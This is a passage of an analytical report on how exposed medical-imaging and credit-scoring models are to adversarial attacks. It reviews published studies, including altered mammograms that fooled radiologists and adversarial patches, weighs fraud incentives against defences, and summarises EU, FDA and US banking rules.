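Perturbation budgets also differ between papers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a main limit of 4/255 and describes 8/255 as common for everyday photographs. A medical model that failed as often at 4/255 as a photograph model did at 8/255 would be the more fragile of the two. The study also found that medical models trained only on non-robust features still performed well above chance.

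Validity matters more for medical records than for images. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) tests attacks on a model that chooses which questions to ask a patient and then predicts whether the patient will die within four years. It applies 247 rules to keep the altered answers plausible, such as that a patient with diabetes should have raised blood sugar. Six white-box attacks succeeded 33% to 65% of the time. Black-box attackers would probably do worse, since they know less about the model.

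Credit scoring can't be compared with image classification in this way, because changes in income and brightness have no common scale. The best evidence that credit models are exposed is that thousands of valid altered loan records changed the output of Zeng and colleagues' research model, although some of those records may describe honest changes in an applicant's circumstances.

### Whether anyone notices

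Zhou and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether altered mammograms could deceive both a model and radiologists. They trained a research model to detect breast cancer, then trained two image generators, one to remove cancerous tissue and one to insert it. The table shows the results at the higher of the two resolutions they tested.

| Original image | Correct before the change | Of these, wrong after the change |
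|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 44 of 74 | 42 (95.5%) |
| No cancer | 319 of 364 | 209 (65.5%) |

Overall, the model misjudged 251 (69.1%) of the 363 images that it had originally classified correctly. This rate is closer to the lower figure because most of the images showed no cancer.

This was not a black-box attack, because each generator trained against a second network that evaluated its images and started with the cancer model's own weights. The generators also trained on images from the same medical center. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use mammograms from elsewhere, but they didn't test this.

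The five breast radiologists in the study then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real.

| Reader | Years of experience | Altered images spotted | Real images recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 94% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 100% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 94% |
| 5 | Less than 1 | 44% | 61% |

Experience made no obvious difference, and the fifth reader did little better than guessing. Even the fourth reader's results would cause problems in a clinic where attacks were rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, this reader would have a 71% chance of spotting it but would also reject about 60 unaltered ones.

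Radiologists would probably spot fewer altered images in ordinary work, when nobody has asked them to look for fakes. But they would have the patient's notes and earlier scans, which could make an inserted or missing tumor look suspicious.

Zhou and colleagues point out that adding only faint noise leaves the tumor visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan can see that the model is wrong. Finlayson and colleagues reply that an attacker would choose borderline images, on which even specialists disagree. Such images may also be close to the model's decision boundary, in which case a smaller change would be enough to fool it.

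*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* also finds that attacks on medical images are easy to detect automatically, so software may catch what people miss. Attackers can respond, though. Liu mentions a later method that keeps the features a model extracts from an altered image within the normal range.

A lender may ask for payslips or bank statements before paying out, and a false income figure then has to pass that check. If the lender pays without checking, a default months later may look like any other, and the lender may never learn that the application was false. This premise therefore depends more on the lender's procedures than on its model.

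### Whether it is easier than ordinary fraud

Bortsova and colleagues consider adversarial attacks more feasible than other malicious changes to medical images, and therefore more likely. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the simplest alternative, submitting another patient's image, could be detected because X-rays, retinal photographs and skin photographs can be as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones, or look for the same person's images in other claims. An adversarial attack adds faint noise that leaves these personal features intact.

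Finlayson and colleagues also compared two kinds of visible patch: a copy of a real image that the model strongly associated with the wrong answer, and an adversarial patch built on a surrogate. The table shows the target's accuracy.

| Input | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
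| Adversarial patch | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

So an adversarial patch works far better than crude editing. But an insurer careful enough to check patients' identities could also require scanners to store a hash of each image, a short code calculated from its contents. Even a faint change made later would produce a different code. Finlayson and colleagues propose this defense but note that it wouldn't stop a patch placed in front of the camera, which changes the image before the device records it.

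More importantly, ordinary fraud needs no machine learning. Finlayson and colleagues describe a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and received a 22-year prison sentence, but they don't suggest that he altered any images. Upcoding only requires entering a different code on a form. An adversarial attack becomes worthwhile once a model blocks these easier methods, which is why their example of a dermatology attack starts with an insurer that uses a model to check every claim.

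A loan applicant can likewise overstate income without sending any test queries. An applicant could use an adversarial search to find which field to falsify and by how much, which would make the lie smaller and perhaps harder to notice. But the applicant still has to lie and risk prosecution.

None of the clinical or financial studies discussed above reports a confirmed criminal attack of this kind on a diagnostic or credit-scoring model. Researchers carried out the successful attacks on the check readers, the production fraud detector and the skin cancer apps. The lack of reported criminal attacks is only weak evidence that criminals haven't tried, because a successful attack could look like an ordinary error, and a bank or hospital that discovered one would have little reason to publicize it.

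Real attacks on other classifiers are easier to find. Spammers have long misspelled words or added harmless ones to get past filters. The phishing attackers that Vassilev and colleagues describe also relied on simple tricks, and someone defrauding an insurer or a lender would probably try simple methods first.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act is binding law and names adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, developers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model fail.

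These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud. For AI in products covered by Annex I, they start on August 2, 2028. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* gives medical devices as an example.

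Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender could therefore keep using a model introduced in early 2027 without ever having to meet Article 15.

Article 15 also sets no perturbation size, query budget or maximum success rate, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and hope to inform the technical standards. It is unclear whether a doctor who is allowed to submit images, but alters them first, counts as an unauthorized third party.

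The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the draft lists model evasion, another name for adversarial attacks, among the risks that developers of certain software devices should address when they apply to sell a product. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device center, said the center planned to issue a final version. That version is on the "B-list" of an FDA guidance agenda.

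FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but it can influence what reviewers ask. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft appeared, including some about devices that never connect to the internet. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that the exemption for decision support software excludes anything that analyzes medical images, so developers of image-reading software can't avoid review by calling it decision support. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI.

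US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical and AI models, including those bought from vendors, but not generative AI or AI agents. It recommends testing and validating models, then monitoring their performance, but its sections on these subjects do not mention adversarial inputs.

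The bank guidance is not enforceable either, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies have promised to ask for information about how banks manage AI risks, so more specific guidance may follow.

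### Diagnosis

Smaller changes can probably fool diagnostic models than are needed to fool models that classify everyday photographs, but that doesn't make every diagnostic system especially exposed. In a hospital where a radiologist reads each scan, an outsider has little access and no obvious way to profit, and the radiologist can still see the evidence of disease through faint noise. A consumer app is easy to query, and no doctor may see the photograph, but the user wants the right answer.

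The argument is strongest for an insurer's model that automatically approves payments using images supplied by the doctor who will receive the money. Such systems don't seem to be common yet. The doctor has a motive, controls the input and can choose borderline cases. The doctor might be unable to query the model, but a good surrogate could make up for that. The concern that Finlayson and colleagues raise is reasonable for this kind of system.

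### Credit scoring

People have an obvious motive to attack credit scoring models but little opportunity. Most of the very high success rates on research models come from tests in which queries carried no penalty and nobody checked the application. A real applicant gets few attempts, usually under a real name, and doesn't need an algorithm to lie about income. Card thieves can try more often, but they may lose a card each time a payment is blocked.

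Spam filters are more exposed than diagnostic or credit-scoring models in nearly every respect. A spammer profits from messages that get through, can test them on a personal account for almost nothing, and doesn't need to deceive an expert. Credit scoring would become more exposed if a lender gave instant decisions before verifying applicants' identities, because one person could then submit hundreds of slightly different applications.
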